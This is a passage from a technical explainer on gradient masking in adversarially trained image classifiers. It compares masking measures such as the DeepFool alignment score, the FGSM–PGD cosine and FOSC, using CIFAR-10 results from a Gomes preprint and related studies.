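The first sign indicates that the iterative attack got stuck. Gomes adds a nearly opposite sign, in which a single-step attack fails but a stronger attack succeeds. The gradient at the image is then misleading, but an attack that recomputes the gradient along the way can recover.

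A defence can pass the whole checklist and still rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives an example in which injecting noise into two networks improved their accuracy under FGSM and PGD. When the attacker averaged gradients over the noise, the networks were less accurate with the noise than without it.

### How single-step training bends the loss

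One network in the Gomes study, trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255, is an extreme case. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71 per cent on unperturbed images, 77 per cent after FGSM changed every pixel value by 8/255, and 88.5 per cent when the change was 16/255. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, and it probably raised accuracy because the network had learned gradients whose signs reveal that label.

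A small ripple in F is enough to defeat a single step. Add one to the two-pixel classifier:

$$F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.8 + 0.1\,\sin(200\,t), \qquad t = 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.28.$$

The ripple changes F by at most 0.1 and reduces the distance from the image (0.8, 0.6) to the boundary from 0.2 to 0.18. But the ripple is steep, so the gradient at the image changes from (3, 4) to (19, −8), which is 73 degrees off the shortest path. FGSM now darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. That raises the linear part of F by ε, and the label stays the same for any budget. An attack that takes very small steps first moves to the bottom of the ripple, where the gradient is (3, 4) again, and then reaches the boundary.

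*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why training can produce such bends. A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can satisfy its training objective equally well by becoming robust or by making the linear approximation of its loss so poor that the single-step attack generates harmless examples.

They found evidence of it in Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 for the standard version and 0.02 for a version trained on single-step examples. The trained version's gradients were longer on average (0.17 against 0.10), so flat scores near the images were not the cause. The trained version also showed the second sign on the checklist. Its error rate was 26.6 per cent on single-step perturbations computed from its own gradients and 36.3 per cent on those computed on a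 different, undefended network. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also strengthened the attack, because it moved the image out of the sharply curved region.

The change can happen suddenly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1 per cent to zero under PGD but rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent under FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Within the same epoch, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

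They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which let them find the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise, so a tiny change in the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

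Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a training penalty of one minus that cosine. Unlike CURE's penalty, it depends only on the gradient's direction. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, but training with it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

### DeepFool alignment as a masking score

Gomes wanted to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients, without having to design a special attack for each defence. One proposed score is C, the cosine between the gradient of F at the image and the gradient of F at DeepFool's end point, averaged over images. (Gomes calls it "robustness information" in the preprint's text and "gradient information" in its tables.) If DeepFool finds the nearest boundary point, C equals A, so a masked network should score low.

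The study covered 25 CIFAR-10 networks: three undefended, eleven with simple defences and eleven from published work. It used the checklist and the additional sign to identify six as masked. The table shows accuracy under three attacks at 8/255, the DeepFool score C, and a competing score (the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations).

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | C | FGSM–PGD cosine |
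|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Standard ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Standard WideResNet-28 | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| PGD training, 8/255 | 35% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CURE | 40.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial training by Gowal and colleagues | 68% | 65% | 61.5% | 0.53 | 0.75 |
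| Masked: FGSM training, 16/255 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Masked: FGSM training, 8/255, after collapse | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Masked: single-step training towards the least likely class, 16/255 | 57% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Masked: gradient clipping | 54% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Masked: Adversarial Interpolation | 76% | 73.5% | 39% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Masked: Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39% | 0.21 | 0.48 |

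Gradient clipping caps the weight gradients during otherwise normal training. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences. Both show the fifth sign, since doubling PGD's budget lowered their accuracy by only 3.5 and 6 points respectively.

C clearly identifies these three networks, which have the lowest values of all 25. On training images, their scores fell to 0.02 or less, so their gradients were almost perpendicular to the normals at DeepFool's end points. But C fails to identify the three networks with single-step training. The FGSM network that loses all its accuracy under PGD scores 0.79, well above the 0.53 of Gowal and colleagues' network, which keeps 61.5 per cent under AutoAttack. The FGSM network also scores 0.79 on training images, higher than either PGD-trained network, so the choice of test images does not explain its high score.

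To check the ranking, we can pair each masked network with each of the 16 other defended networks, which gives 96 pairs. C is lower for the masked network in 81 pairs, compared with about 48 expected from guessing. The FGSM–PGD cosine correctly identifies the masked network in all 96 pairs, as does the average cosine between the perturbations of successive PGD iterations, which Gomes calls PGD collinearity. The error of a linear approximation to the top logit also identifies it in all 96 at a budget of 8/255, and the length of the loss gradient does so in 86. Gomes likewise rated the DeepFool score the weakest and the two PGD-based cosines the best, based on how well they correlated with the gaps between FGSM accuracy and accuracy under stronger attacks.

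The preprint has a single author and no sign of peer review, and it still contains drafting notes such as "should I remove this paragraph?". Its accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they were measured on 200 test images, with a standard error of up to 3.5 points. Sampling error could explain why FGSM appears to raise one network's accuracy from 71 to 77 per cent, but not why accuracy falls from 77 per cent under FGSM to zero under PGD. It also could not explain that network's score of 0.79, because the scores rest on 5,000 images per network.

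### Why the score ranks networks badly

Gomes suggests that the alignment score may depend on how well DeepFool works on each network. AttackBench supports this, since DeepFool's l2 score in that benchmark varied widely between networks and was close to zero on the one with obfuscated gradients. When DeepFool stops at a poor end point, the boundary normal there has little to do with the shortest path.

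The preprint also suggests that robust networks have more distant boundaries, so the gradient can change direction more before reaching them. The scores of defended networks without masking fit this explanation well. The eight with AutoAttack accuracies below 35 per cent score between 0.81 and 0.91, the one at 42.5 per cent scores 0.73, and the seven above 50 per cent score between 0.51 and 0.66. Architecture may contribute to these differences, because the study includes both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28 networks and warns against comparing scores between architectures.

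The standard ResNet-18, which has no defence, scores 0.78 after 20 epochs of training and 0.34 after 100, and distance to the boundary does not explain the difference. AutoAttack reduces both networks to zero accuracy at 8/255, so their boundaries must both be much closer than is typical of robust networks, although the two distances could still differ. The longer training probably increased the curvature of F, which also changes the gradient's direction. Because the score can change this much without any defence, no fixed threshold can identify masking.

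A more basic problem is that DeepFool often misses the nearest boundary point, so C need not equal A. On a ResNet-18, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found an average B of only 0.14. Suppose an attack on the rippled two-pixel classifier ends at (0.68, 0.44), which is still on the boundary. The gradient there is (19, −8), the same as at the image, so C is 1 and the network appears to have perfect gradients, but A is only 0.28. Reporting B, which is 0.24, together with C would have exposed the error. Nobody has measured B on the masked networks in the study, so it is unclear how much of their scores comes from bad end points.

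C compares gradients over the short distance to DeepFool's end point, whereas the accuracy figures depend on what happens after a much longer step. DeepFool's median perturbation on a normally trained WRN-28-10 had an l2 length of 0.26, while an FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74. In the masked networks, Gomes found that the loss along the gradient rose sharply close to the image and then fell again. If the boundary lies within that sharp rise, the gradient could lead to the nearest boundary point and still be useless at 8/255. The FGSM network's 0.79 would then be a fair measure of A but a poor test for masking.

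A more accurate attack would help distinguish these last two explanations. If bad end points cause the high score, the attack should find closer boundary points with different normals, and C should fall. If scale is the cause, C should stay high, and FGSM should start to succeed at budgets much smaller than 8/255. The study tested FGSM only at 8/255 and 16/255.

C also uses the gradient of a difference between logits, while FGSM, PGD and most definitions of masking use the gradient of the loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that networks trained on voting data were often so confident that rounding errors reduced the loss gradient to zero. Their logits can still have useful gradients, and an attack loss based on logit differences overcame the problem. C could therefore be high even when standard PGD has no gradient to follow.

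Using logits does not rule out every misleading gradient either. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler cause of overestimated robustness than obfuscated gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), the gradient of one term in the attack's loss dominates the others and pushes the attack in a poor direction. The margin F has two terms, one logit for each class, so its gradient could have the same problem.

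### Other ways to measure masking

The FGSM–PGD cosine doesn't require running DeepFool, and it compares the two attacks' directions at the perturbation budget of interest. With the ten-step PGD used in the Gomes study, it takes 11 gradient computations per image. AutoAttack took about 700 to 1,500 per image on the adversarially trained networks that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested.

However, the cosine's perfect result on the 96 pairs is partly circular, because the study identified masked networks largely by comparing FGSM with stronger attacks, including PGD, and the cosine also compares FGSM with PGD. Nor can the cosine distinguish a masked network from an undefended one. The standard ResNet-18 scores 0.06 after 100 epochs, as low as the masked FGSM networks. That ResNet would also count as masked by the sign that Gomes added, since its accuracy is 43 per cent under FGSM and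 zero under PGD. A low cosine is therefore informative mainly for a network that already appears robust.

Measures of local linearity have a similar weakness. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the error of a linear approximation to the loss to detect catastrophic overfitting, and finds that high error and catastrophic overfitting coincide. But *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reports that, in experiments on a simple network, high local linearity was not necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting. A nonlinear loss is therefore a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, but an attack is still needed to confirm it.

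More recent work looks at whether PGD has finished its search. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an l-infinity budget ε and an attack that has moved the image from $x^{(0)}$ to $x^{(k)}$, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x^{(k)})\|_1 - \nabla L(x^{(k)})^\top (x^{(k)} - x^{(0)}).$$

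The first term is the largest increase in loss that the final gradient predicts for any perturbation within the budget. The second is the increase it predicts for the perturbation that PGD found. Suppose the final gradient is (−3, −4) and ε is 0.1. The perturbation (−0.1, −0.1) gives a FOSC of zero, while (−0.1, 0.1) gives 0.8 because the gradient predicts that moving the second pixel the other way would increase the loss. A high value means that PGD stopped before it converged. FOSC is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, so it would not detect the kind of masking seen in the voting networks.

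Li and colleagues also average the cosine between the signs of the loss gradients over all pairs of PGD steps, a close relative of PGD collinearity. They applied both measures to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed version. With identical settings on CIFAR-100, two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these accuracies:

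| Run | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack (no gradients) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked run looks better when judged by PGD alone. Masking occurred in seven of ten runs with these settings, in all ten with half the batch size, and in none of the ten with double the batch size. Both measures changed abruptly in the epoch when masking began, while PGD accuracy hardly changed. When Li and colleagues added noise to the images in ten batches after each epoch with a high FOSC, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 14.7 to 4.5 points.

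Talluri has since built FOSC into an automated testing tool and reports that 92 per cent of the configurations the tool flagged were masked. This self-reported figure does not measure how many masked networks the tool missed.

None of these later measures uses a minimum-norm attack, and no published study appears to have recomputed the DeepFool score with a more accurate attack. SuperDeepFool would be an obvious choice because it is more accurate than DeepFool and still fast.
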